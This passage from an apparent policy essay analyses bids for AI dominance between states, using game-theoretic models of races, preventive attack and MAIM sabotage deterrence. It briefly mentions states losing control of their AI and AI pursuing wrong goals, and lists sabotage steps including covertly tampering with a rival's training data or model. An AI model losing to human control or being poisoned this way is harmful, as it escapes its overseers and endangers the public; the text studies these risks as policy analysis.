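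Aschenbrenner sees much of this danger himself. He expects "tremendous" incentives for a first strike, and thinks a narrow win would probably be pyrrhic, bringing the world to the brink of self-destruction. His plan therefore needs a lead of perhaps two years, to leave time to slow down for safety. If the lead is only two months, he expects the United States to rush ahead with no margin for error. Parrack estimates that the American research lead is a few months, which is closer to two months than to two years, although the much larger American advantage in computing power could widen it.

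Amodei puts more weight on persuasion. In a 2024 essay, which Mateusz quotes, he proposed an "entente" of democracies that would gain a clear, perhaps only temporary, advantage in AI. It would use military superiority as a threat and a share in AI's benefits as an incentive, until its worst adversaries decided they were better off not competing with democracies. In a fuller version from June 2026, members would share chips with each other and deny them to adversaries, coordinate their safety rules, defend one another and reject AI-powered repression. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with like-minded democracies and admit any country that met its standards, ideally the whole world. Failing that, it would be well placed to "contain and outcompete the regimes that remain committed to repression".

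Such a coalition would not be a singleton, because its members would remain sovereign. If it stalled, it might leave behind a useful alliance with common safety rules, which a lone bidder would not. But to outsiders it could look much like a bid. Amodei compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and he wants the disadvantages of staying outside to be clear. The Chinese government would have to give up methods by which it rules in order to join. It would very likely feel threatened. Whether it responded by arming or by bargaining would depend on how it judged its chances of catching up.

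Amodei seeks predominance because he distrusts a balance of power. In his January 2026 essay he imagines several powers with strong AI, none able to overpower the others, and fears that every autocracy among them could still repress its own people indefinitely. Anyone who shares that fear will see great danger in holding back. Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to America's security interests. He describes the contest as a suicide race, in which both sides lose massively if either reaches the finish. That outcome would be a catastrophe rather than a stalled bid, so his warning strengthens the case against bidding but gives no reason to think partial failure more likely.

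### Whether the winner could dominate

Aschenbrenner's plan requires that the leader in AI be able to overpower everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the leader could. They picture AI progress as a series of capability levels. Advocates of racing seem to assume that a leader who reaches a certain level can dominate everyone below it, even a rival one level behind. Power may instead depend on the size of the gap, so that a country with level-30 AI could dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, winning the race by one level would achieve very little.

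The gap might stay small for several reasons. Each advance at the frontier may require more resources than the last, while followers can learn cheaply by training their own systems on the leader's outputs. Military strength also depends on large numbers of weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. Most importantly, a rival can steal the finished system. On a five-level scale of cybersecurity, whose top level means protection from the best-resourced state attackers, AI companies reportedly generally reach level 2 or 3. Reaching level 4 or 5 would take far more than a few months of quick fixes. Aschenbrenner also thinks China could easily steal the key methods unless American companies improved their security.

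The evidence about theft is the strongest part of this argument, because specialists can examine the defences against it now. The idea that domination depends on a wide gap between the two sides is plausible but untested. A theft would also lead fairly directly to partial failure, since both sides would then have formidable AI and the victim would have a new grievance. Sabotage or a missile strike on a data centre might have a similar result. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence among states, relies on the threat of such attacks.

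A rapid loop of AI self-improvement could still open a gap between the leading state and its rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the loop would also make it harder for people to keep control of the AI, and that a state which has lost control of its AI has no strategic advantage. On this argument, a bid is less likely to succeed because it is more likely to end in catastrophe, but there is no reason to expect more partial failures. They call none of their reasons conclusive and claim only that domination is less likely than advocates suppose.

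They then revise a simple table of payoffs for two states that must choose whether to race. The advocates' view gives one state the following payoffs, and the revised figures stand after the arrows:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 → 3 | 2 → 1 |

In the advocates' version, racing is better whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, to account for the dangers of a race, and from 4 to 3 when a state races alone, to account for doubts about domination. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Racing now does as well as holding back if the rival holds back, and better, by 1 to 0, if the rival races. A state therefore never does worse by racing, provided its choice doesn't affect the rival's.

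Restraint is therefore better than racing only if it makes the rival less likely to race. Let q be the chance that the rival races if the state races, and p the chance that it races if the state holds back. Racing is worth 3(1 − q) + q, or 3 − 2q, and holding back is worth 3(1 − p), or 3 − 3p. Holding back is better when p is less than two-thirds of q. If the rival is certain to race when the state does, restraint must reduce that chance to below about 67 per cent. The exact threshold means little, since only the order of the payoffs is meant to count, but the argument depends on restraint having some such effect on the rival.

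They argue that one government's decision to race strongly influences another's. By this argument, a state that races convinces its opponent that mutual restraint is impossible and that only racing can prevent domination. In 2025 they saw no race to AGI under way, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between leading companies and countries, and many frontier models were free to download. Those facts count against the claim that a race was already inevitable, but they do not show how far one government's decision depends on another's. The authors take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race regardless.

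## What game models of the race predict

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised table, a state that expects its rival to hold back gets a payoff of 3 whether it races or holds back too. Other authors think racing alone would be much worse than that, or much better, and their models predict different behaviour. The models can help calculate what a government would have to believe for racing to make sense, and how a stalled bid might change those beliefs, though they cannot show who is right about the stakes.

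### A race that neither side wants

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman adopt two assumptions from advocates of racing without defending them. The first is that artificial superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost every mental task) would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments are rational, understand this, and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts both should want to avoid the race.

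The paper describes three dangers. A rival that fears for its nuclear deterrent may risk war to stop the project. The state may lose control of its AI, especially if the AI improves fast enough to open a decisive lead. Finally, the few people in charge of the AI could overpower their own country's institutions, so an American victory might end American democracy. The paper puts no probabilities on these dangers, but each grows with the military advantage that makes the race attractive. Secrecy doesn't easily solve the problem, because rivals who can't keep pace by stealing the research have more reason to attack.

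The result is a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to race. The paper illustrates it with these payoffs to a state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

Let b be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. On average, holding back is worth 10b and racing is worth 2b + 1(1 − b), or 1 + b. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 10b ≥ 1 + b, or when b is at least 1/9 (about 11 per cent), so a state could be almost 90 per cent sure that its rival was racing and still do better by holding back.

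The paper's printed table gives this game only if the second number in each cell is the row player's payoff, but game theorists normally put the row player's payoff first. Under the normal convention, a state gets 2 for being the only one to hold back and 0 for racing alone, so restraint is always better and there is no dilemma. The surrounding text makes clear that Katzke and Futerman mean the game with the dilemma.

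A stalled bid could push a rival's estimate of the chance that a state will hold back below one in nine. Suppose the rival starts with an estimate of 40 per cent, then learns that the state has just spent three years seeking control of the world. The rival thinks a state that will hold back in future had a 10 per cent chance of making such a bid, perhaps under an earlier government, while a state that will keep racing had a 90 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, the chance of restraint falls to 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.54), or about 7 per cent. The rival should now race, and the state should race in reply. Each gets 1 instead of the 10 it could have had, even though the bid gave nobody control. If the rival had thought a state that will hold back had a 20 per cent chance of making the bid, its estimate would have fallen only to about 13 per cent, and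 it should still have held back.

Holding back is the better choice if a state thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above about 11 per cent, but this threshold depends on the payoffs. A state that races against a restrained rival loses 8 (10 − 2), while a state that holds back against a racing rival loses 1 (1 − 0). The threshold is the second loss divided by the sum of the two. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50 per cent. If holding back alone led to conquest, which a government valued at −10, it would be 58 per cent. With Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised payoffs it is 100 per cent, although they also oppose racing.

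*The Manhattan Trap* can defend the small gap between 1 and 0, because a state that cares mainly about survival has little to lose once a deadly race is under way. A government that expects to survive a race, but not a rival's victory, would consider that gap too small. The paper also gives an example in which the US government sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If the government considers the two outcomes equally bad, it is rational for it to race.

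Inspections don't have to be perfect, because the parties don't need to trust each other completely. Arms treaties often fail because inspectors who can detect cheating can also learn military secrets. Katzke and Futerman expect this to be less of a problem with superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that outsiders can observe from a distance. They concede that developers would be harder to catch if they could train a system across many small sites.

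### Racing whatever the rival does

The usual defence of racing is that a rival will race anyway. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that this defence treats the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The essay rejects the comparison, while a report from RAND, an American policy research institute, works out when the comparison holds.

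Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, imagine two countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Their model has four variables:

- A is the payoff to the country that gets AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology.
- c is the harm that both countries suffer if either accelerates, including misuse, loss of control and great-power conflict.
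- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still comes first when its rival accelerates. It is below one half.

If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. A country that accelerates alone raises its chance from 0.5 to 1 − x, and so gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before paying c. Racing is better whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A is 12, B is 8 and x is 0.25, the gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × (12 − 8), or 1. If c is below 1, both countries race, and both end up worse off by c than if neither had raced. If c is above 1, neither country wants to accelerate first, but each would accelerate if the other did, because the harm would happen anyway and it could still gain by competing for the prize.

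When c is 9, these numbers reproduce the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap* exactly: 10, 0, 2 and 1. The two papers describe different games, but both games belong to the same model, and the size of the shared harm, c, determines which one applies. In general, a country should hold back if the chance that its rival will do so is at least the private gain divided by the shared harm. That ratio is 1/9 when c is 9 and 1/2 when c is 2. Neither paper measures c. The RAND model also assumes that both governments agree on its value, but in practice one might see a trust dilemma where the other sees a prisoner's dilemma.

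Abraham and colleagues then let the race last for many rounds. In each round there is a chance p that nobody reaches AGI, and the countries collect ordinary returns from the AI they have. These are C for each country if both keep to the baseline, D for each if both accelerate, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If each country must pick one pace and stick to it, mutual restraint is stable when

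((1 − p) ÷ p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

Restraint is therefore easier if AGI is far off, if coming first is worth little more than coming second, if the shared harm is large, and if the benefits of careful development are large. With a gain of 1, a harm of 0.5 and a 90 per cent chance each round that AGI does not arrive, C has to exceed F by only about 0.06 for restraint to hold. But F may well be larger than C, since a country that speeds ahead alone would normally take customers from its rival.

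The threat of punishment can solve this problem. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both countries keep to the baseline until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. If AGI is far enough away, the threat works whenever C is greater than D, because countries lose more from years of joint racing than they gain from a single round of cheating. The threat also requires each country to be able to see what the other is doing.

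If the threat of a permanent race fails to deter a country from accelerating, the result resembles a stalled bid, in which AGI does not arrive and neither country ever returns to restraint. A government that used this strategy would turn one failed attempt, or one mistaken intelligence report, into a permanent race. A more forgiving strategy would do less damage after a failed bid but would also deter bids less.

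### How bad a catastrophe has to be

Roussel and colleagues calculate how bad a catastrophe must seem before governments prefer to pause. In their model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if the racer wins, and pausing carries none. A safe win is worth 1, and K measures how bad a catastrophe is on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits to 1 if it gets nothing. L is a state's chance of losing when both sides behave alike, and σ measures uncertainty about the technology. When σ is small, the more capable side almost always wins.

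A state does better to pause against a rival that pauses if

K ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × L − 1

and to pause against a rival that races if

K ≥ (0.85W ÷ 0.15) × (e^(0.15/σ) − 1) × L − 1

For two equal states, with L at one half, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | K at which a mutual pause is stable | K at which a state pauses even if its rival races |
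|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both states race below the lower threshold and pause above the higher one. Between the two, they face a trust dilemma. In the top row, this middle range covers every government that thinks a catastrophe would be between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad as victory would be good.

Unequal states can end up in "subversion", the model's term for a leader pausing while the follower races. With W at 1 and σ at 0.1, a leader that has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both sides behave alike will pause even against a racing rival once K reaches about 1.4. The follower will keep racing against a paused leader until K reaches about 3.6, because the pause gives it its best chance of catching up. A cautious leader's restraint may therefore encourage a desperate rival.

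Roussel and colleagues do not model a stalled bid, but their thresholds suggest that one could have opposite effects. If the bid made the powers more hostile, W might rise from 0.7 to 1, which would double the lower threshold. If the bid failed because the technology fell short, governments might also doubt that superintelligence was possible, and a rise in σ from 0.1 to 0.2 would halve the lower threshold, reversing the increase. After both changes, the higher threshold would have fallen from 5.9 to 2.2. By this reckoning, a bid that fails for technical reasons does less harm than one wrecked by a rival, because sabotage increases hostility without giving anyone reason to doubt the technology.

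In this model, a "pause" still ends with one of the states getting superintelligence, slowly and without risk. The model therefore applies more to careful development than to a lasting ban.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that the winner takes nearly everything, and concludes that racing is the only rational strategy even when it could ruin everyone. Each side chooses when to deploy its AI, and deploying sooner brings a higher risk of ruin. Because each counts only its own losses, half of the total, both deploy sooner than would be best for the pair. In this model, inspections slow the race during development but make the final stage, when one side might break out of the agreement, less stable. That is a serious problem for the treaty in *The Manhattan Trap*, which relies on inspections to sustain trust when the prize is largest.

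### Mutual sabotage and repeated play

Governments can also compete by damaging each other's projects. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China and finds that cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but that the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. This outcome resembles a partial failure, since both countries grow more slowly than they could and have good reason to resent each other.

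Root then adds three complications in turn: "wonder weapons" that might follow an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Cooperation to limit the spread of AGI becomes possible only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that build up, such as misuse or AI that pursues the wrong goals.

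Repetition makes matters worse in Root's models but can sustain restraint in those of Abraham and colleagues. An example in James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) suggests how such results can differ. Two gunslingers each prefer peace to a duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Expecting to share the town for many years does not restrain them, because a dead gunslinger cannot retaliate. The grim trigger likewise works only if the victim of cheating remains strong enough to punish it. Repeated dealings can therefore restrain states that compete for a modest lead in AI, but not states that expect the winner to disarm everyone else. Once a bid has clearly stalled, punishment becomes possible again, which is a reason to think some cooperation could recover.

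Fearon also calculates when an advantage in striking first rules out a stable peace. Suppose a state would win 70 per cent of wars that it started, but only 40 per cent of wars in which the enemy struck first. Without outside enforcement, no peaceful settlement can hold if the two sides' combined costs of fighting are less than 30 per cent of the value of what is in dispute, which is the gap between those two chances of winning. A nuclear war would cost far more than that. Hacking a data centre might cost much less, so the same reasoning suggests that sabotage is more likely than invasion. Fearon thought that first-strike advantages had probably made a few wars more likely, but not by ruling out peace on their own.

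A stalled bid may also bring in more contestants, as it did in the invented case, where two rivals started AI projects. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, the industry spends more on speed and the risk of disaster rises. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. States have aims besides profit, but they too must choose between speed and safety.

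### A promise that nobody can enforce

Fearon described the commitment problem, a cause of war that, unlike the security dilemma, remains even when states understand each other perfectly. Both sides would prefer some peaceful deal to war, but one of them will later have reason to break it, and no higher authority can enforce the deal. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) showed that large, rapid shifts in power cause several versions of this problem, including preventive wars and disputes over territory that would strengthen whoever held it.

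A simple version has two periods, now and later. A bidder is building an AI that will be ready at the end of the first period, and a rival must decide whether to attack before then. The two states divide benefits, such as territory and trade, that are worth 1 now and 3 later. If they fight, the winner takes all the benefits from then on. The rival has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war now, and fighting would reduce its payoff by 0.5. Attacking now is therefore worth 0.5 × 4 − 0.5, or 1.5, to the rival.

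Both sides would do better with a peaceful deal, since an even split would give each of them 2. But the rival needs at least 1.5 in total to accept peace, and the bidder can give it at most 1 now, so the rival needs a promise of at least 0.5 later. By then the bidder will be stronger and will give the rival only as much as the rival could get by fighting at that point. If the rival's chance of winning later is w, that amount is 3w − 0.5, or zero if the result is negative. Peace is therefore worth less than 1.5 to the rival whenever w is below one third.

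If the AI would cut the rival's chance of winning from 50 to 40 per cent, the two can keep the peace, but if it would cut the chance to 20 per cent, the rival attacks. This happens even though neither side wants war for its own sake or has misunderstood the other. A decisive strategic advantage would bring the rival's chance close to zero. A guarantee of good behaviour would not help because, as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both states know it would be worthless later.

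The rival's losses from fighting must also be small enough. If they exceeded 1, attacking would be worth less than 1 to the rival, and the bidder could secure peace by giving up everything it has to offer now. Nuclear retaliation would raise those losses far above 1, which is one reason to doubt that a nuclear power would attack another over AI. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence and concludes that the risk of such a war is significant. A race could also lead to war indirectly. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to end in fighting.

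Even a successful effort to avoid war may be wasteful. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (2021) models trade wars. In the model, a rising power can discourage an attack by keeping a trade barrier that hurts both sides, because the barrier leaves the winner less to gain. States that avoided war over AI in this way would still be poorer than if they could trust each other.

Better information about a rival's aims can make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain made concessions to Hitler in the 1930s partly because it was unsure how much he wanted, and went to war once it was confident that he wanted more than it would ever give. A protective bid could likewise make rivals less willing to compromise by removing their doubts about what the bidder wants.

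Patell and Guest (2026) ask in *Demonstrating Restraint* whether the United States could reassure its rivals by promising not to threaten their survival. In their basic game, a state that may be either restrained or aggressive makes a pledge that carries a penalty if broken. The rival then attacks or waits, and if it waits, the state gains a decisive advantage. An aggressive state will make the same pledge as a restrained one, because it suffers the penalty only if it breaks the pledge. The pledge therefore prevents war only if the penalty would be at least as large as an aggressive state's gain from domination. Damage to a country's reputation is unlikely to be that severe. One speculative alternative is an automatic penalty, such as a switch that cuts power to military data centres if their owner strikes first, though the owner might still build new centres without the switch.

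Real rivals are less certain of the outcome than this game assumes, which makes reassurance easier. A rival does better to wait if the chance of domination is smaller than the harm from war divided by the harm from domination. If domination is five times as bad as war, the limit is 20 per cent. Suppose the rival sees a 50 per cent chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would use it for domination. The overall chance of domination is 12.5 per cent, so the rival waits.

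An open bid for control might raise the last estimate to 90 per cent and the product to 22.5 per cent, which is enough to make the rival attack. If the bid then stalls and the rival cuts the middle estimate, of America's chances, from 50 per cent to 30, the product falls to 13.5 per cent and the immediate danger passes. But the last estimate stays at 90 per cent, because the rival still thinks that the United States would use such power. When American AI next looks promising and the middle estimate returns to 50 per cent, the product returns to 22.5 per cent and the rival has reason to attack, even if the United States has announced nothing.

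### What happens when stalemate enters the game

Few of these models include a failed bid that both sides survive. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, one country is certain to get AGI eventually, although they suggest extending it to cases in which AGI never arrives or accidents turn the public against it. In Powell's basic model, war eliminates one of the states. In the game by Patell and Guest, one state gains a decisive advantage unless its rival attacks. *The Manhattan Trap* gives racing alone a single payoff of 2, however the race ends. Root's mutual sabotage is closer to a stalemate, but both sides choose it as a policy rather than reaching it through one side's failed attempt at control.

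*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), in which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM, includes a stalled bid in its diagram of possible outcomes for an American superintelligence project. In that outcome, the project outpaces China, escapes sabotage and stays under control, but produces neither superintelligence nor a superweapon. The balance of power barely changes, yet Beijing condemns the attempt to gain a monopoly as a severe escalation. This is very close to a partial failure, though the diagram does not give it a payoff or show how the two governments would behave afterwards.

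Leaving out stalemate also affects the prediction of war. In the two-period example, attacking is worth 1.5 only because the winner keeps everything from then on. A strike that only delayed the bidder's AI would be worth much less, because the rival would have to decide a few years later whether to attack again, this time against an enemy with better defences and a reason for revenge.

Adding the possibility of a stalled bid can turn the trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a state that races against a restrained rival has a 50 per cent chance of gaining control, which it values at 16, and a 50 per cent chance of stalling. If it expects a stall to restore mutual restraint, worth 10, racing alone is worth 13 on average. That is more than the 10 it gets when both hold back, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it expects a stall to lead to a hostile standoff worth 2, racing alone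 is worth only 9. The game is then a trust dilemma, and the state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. With these numbers, the game is a trust dilemma whenever a stall is worth less than 4. Two governments could therefore agree about the technology, the odds and the value of winning, and still choose differently because only one of them expects mutual restraint to return after a failed bid.

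## Whether rivals would attack a bid midway

A rival that expects a bidder to gain control of the world has a reason to wreck the project before it succeeds. Such an attack would be preventive, meaning that a government attacks now because it expects the balance of power to worsen for it later. It could be a missile strike, a computer virus, sabotage by a bribed engineer or an assassination. Game theorists can model when an attack would benefit the rival, but their models need numbers that nobody has. Security researchers instead judge how much of what scholars know about past wars and deterrence applies to AI.

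### What would make a government strike

In the analysis by Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the decision depends on four variables:

- the shift in the balance of power that the government expects
- how well different kinds of attack would work
- how much they would cost
- how inevitable conflict with the rival seems, counting extreme demands by a stronger rival as well as war.

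Suppose a government sees a 30 per cent chance that its rival will use a finished AI to subjugate it, and counts that as a loss of 100. An attack with a 20 per cent chance of preventing this would reduce its expected loss by 0.3 × 0.2 × 100, or 6. The government should not send missiles if it would lose 15 from retaliation. If a computer virus has the same chance of working and the government would lose only 2 by using it, it should send the virus.

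Karl Mueller of RAND argues that poor odds deter an attacker only if attacking is expensive, and that some ways of attacking an AI project are very cheap. He makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers that RAND commissioned with Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

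Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military power, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country to stay ahead. If AI spreads slowly through armies and economies, a country that is behind has time to catch up. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter on AI research, concluded from Burdette and Demelash's finding that teaching politicians how powerful AI may become could make war more likely. A protective bidder can hardly avoid doing this, because it has to persuade its own taxpayers that its AI will overpower every other state, and foreign governments will hear the same speeches. Mueller advises a leading country not to oversell AGI, but he admits that companies looking for investors have a louder voice than the US government.

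Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. In a version titled *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, they made the same comparison for preventive attacks in general, which can be much smaller than wars.

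A 1 per cent chance of war and a 10 per cent chance could both be called "unlikely", but the difference might determine whether a bid is worth making. Informed people also disagree widely about the risk. Patell and Guest, reviewing the same literature, put Burdette at the low end of opinion on preventive conflict and Hendrycks at the high end. No state has had AGI, so nobody can settle the disagreement by counting past cases. The analysis is more useful for identifying the beliefs that would make an attack attractive, because governments can try to change those beliefs.

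A rival might also have reasons not to attack. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the research and put it to use faster. An attack would spoil that plan. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Both reasons are weaker against an open bid for control, since a rival cannot catch up with a state that has already disarmed it.

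### A bidder whose lead is slipping

The finding about monopolies suggests that the bidder may itself become the attacker, a danger that most discussions of racing overlook. If a bidder has AGI but not control, and its nearest rival is two years from building its own, the bidder's advantage over that rival is the largest it will ever be. The rival's project may be small enough to cripple with a few attacks, and the bidder's AI can help plan them.

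In the earlier example, the rival held back from a missile strike because it expected to gain 6 and lose 15. Suppose the bidder sees a 20 per cent chance that a rival with AGI would do it harm, and rates that harm at only 60. If an attack on the rival has a 60 per cent chance of working, the bidder expects to gain 7.2. If its military advantage limits its expected losses to 5, it attacks, even though it has less to fear than the rival had.

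A protective bidder has a further motive to strike a rival. It began the bid because it thought several independent powers with advanced AI would endanger everyone, so it can see attacking the second power that builds AGI as part of its duty. Rivals who foresee this will speed up their own projects.

The best evidence on the other side is that the United States did not attack the Soviet Union while it alone had the atomic bomb. This counts against any claim that a monopolist is bound to strike, but it does not contradict Burdette and Demelash, who claim only that one of two unlikely kinds of war is more likely than the other.

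### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists hope the threat of attack would stop anyone from bidding. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance of AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that AI projects are fairly easy to sabotage, so the great powers are already in the position MAIM describes, whether or not they adopt it as policy.

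A rival would have several steps available, and would move to a harsher one if the milder ones failed:

1. Spies find out what the project can do and where it is vulnerable.
2. Hackers or insiders secretly tamper with the training data or the model, so that the AI turns out worse than its developers expected.
3. Open cyberattacks disable cooling systems or nearby power stations.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy data centres.
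5. The attacker threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, and the dispute becomes a general confrontation.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer this as an alternative to an American crash programme for superintelligence. They argue that such a programme assumes China would accept permanent inferiority, or the risk of being destroyed by somebody else's AI, without trying to prevent either. They expect the programme to provoke the hostility it was meant to make irrelevant.

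MAIM works only while AI projects remain vulnerable, but Burdette and Demelash recommend dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centres so that an attack would achieve too little to be worthwhile. Mueller observes that a state cannot maximise both protection and the vulnerability that reassures its rivals. The choice depends on what the rival fears. Hardening removes the temptation to attack if the rival fears ordinary competition, but takes away its means of self-defence if it fears conquest. In that case, the rival may attack before the hardening is finished.

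### Whether the threat is believable

The week after the proposal appeared, three RAND researchers objected to it in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), and Mazarr restated their objections in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026). They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also argued that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and that there is no obvious point at which to attack because AI improves gradually. A state that expects to reach superintelligence before anyone acts therefore has little reason to stop.

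The number of targets is a strong objection to destroying a whole national AI industry. It is a weaker objection to sabotaging a single project, which might depend on a few very large sites or on one training run that a hacker could spoil. Rehman and colleagues also suggest that a state losing the race might gladly accept the loss of its own AI projects if the leader lost better ones. Retaliation in kind would not deter such a state from a limited attack.

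The objection about intelligence depends on what outsiders can see. Miles Brundage, in the RAND and Perry World House volume, thinks governments can estimate how much computing power a rival has, because few factories make the most advanced chips. They find it much harder to learn what that power is for or who controls it, since a country can rent a data centre abroad. A better algorithm can also get more out of the same chips without any visible change. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that civilian and military AI are so alike that inspectors could tell them apart only by looking deep into a country's industrial and military secrets.

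Spying may reveal progress that satellites cannot detect. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) judges that American security is probably too weak to keep China from following technical progress inside American projects. But according to IAPS, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to artificial superintelligence (ASI). If they are wrong, they could watch a bid closely for years without alarm and then suddenly conclude that it was about to succeed, which would leave little time for any of the milder steps.

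Rivals could also make the opposite mistake and sabotage a project that threatened nobody. Under MAIM, this would happen if a rival mistook a company's ordinary expansion for a bid, or failed to notice that a real bid had stalled.

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended deterrence later in 2025, arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI against them". If so, the alternatives to deterrence are weaker than they look, because a promise of restraint would reassure nobody. The claim also helps answer the charge that the threat is not credible, since a government that expects a rival to use superintelligence against it has much to gain from even a risky attack. But distrust would not give that government better information to act on. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja never consider whether a state could build trust deliberately by demonstrating restraint.

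### Prevention or permanent stalemate

Under MAIM, rivals in effect threaten a bid with partial failure, in which it is expensive and produces no control. In the earlier worked example, the bid raised existential risk by about 1.4 percentage points. Suppose reliable sabotage cuts the bid's chance of success from 40 per cent to 10, raises the chance of partial failure from 45 to 80, and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 5 to 2. Success now removes only 1.5 points of risk, while partial failure adds about 6.1 and catastrophe 1.6, so the bid raises existential risk by about 6.2 points.

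Anyone who would bid for the sake of humanity should then decide against it. But each bid that goes ahead does more than four times as much harm as before. With these invented numbers, MAIM makes the world safer only if it prevents more than about three-quarters of the bids that governments would otherwise make. It might prevent more than that if leaders believe the threat, but it would prevent fewer if, as Mazarr expects, they think they can finish first, or if they care about their country's power and not about the risk to everyone.

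Even if MAIM prevented every open bid, it would share some features with a stalled one. To keep the threat credible, each power would need spies in the other's laboratories and hostile software planted in its power grid. Covert sabotage is hard to trace, so developers whose training run failed for innocent reasons could never be sure that nobody had attacked them. Accusations and greater secrecy would follow, making each power's intelligence about the other worse. Of the four marks of partial failure, MAIM would entrench the hostility and the loss of trust, and shift the arms buildup to cyberweapons. Institutions might fare better, because the powers would have a reason to negotiate rules about which projects count as threatening.

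Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as a temporary way to prevent a reckless dash for superintelligence while governments work out something better. Whether governments manage that depends on relations between the two sides at the time, and years of mutual sabotage would make an agreement harder to reach. The arrangement is easier to defend if the alternative is a race that ends in catastrophe, since the two sides can still resolve a tense standoff.

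### Reassuring rivals, or surviving them

Patell and Guest say that one country "tramples" another if it uses a decisive advantage in AI to threaten that country's survival. A government that expects this may accept a risk of nuclear war to prevent it. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will make such an advantage possible, but rivals can still come to fear it, and a company's work may be enough to cause that fear. After Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program surpassed human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of the American state's.

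Two problems make it hard to calm this fear with promises. The first, which Patell and Guest call the "power shift" problem, is that a state's behavior today, when others can resist it, is weak evidence of how it would behave if they could not. Penalties that look severe today might also seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The second, which they call the "type shift" problem, is that intentions change, because governments lose elections and leaders may grow more ambitious as dominance comes within reach. They add that American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary and won by doing so.

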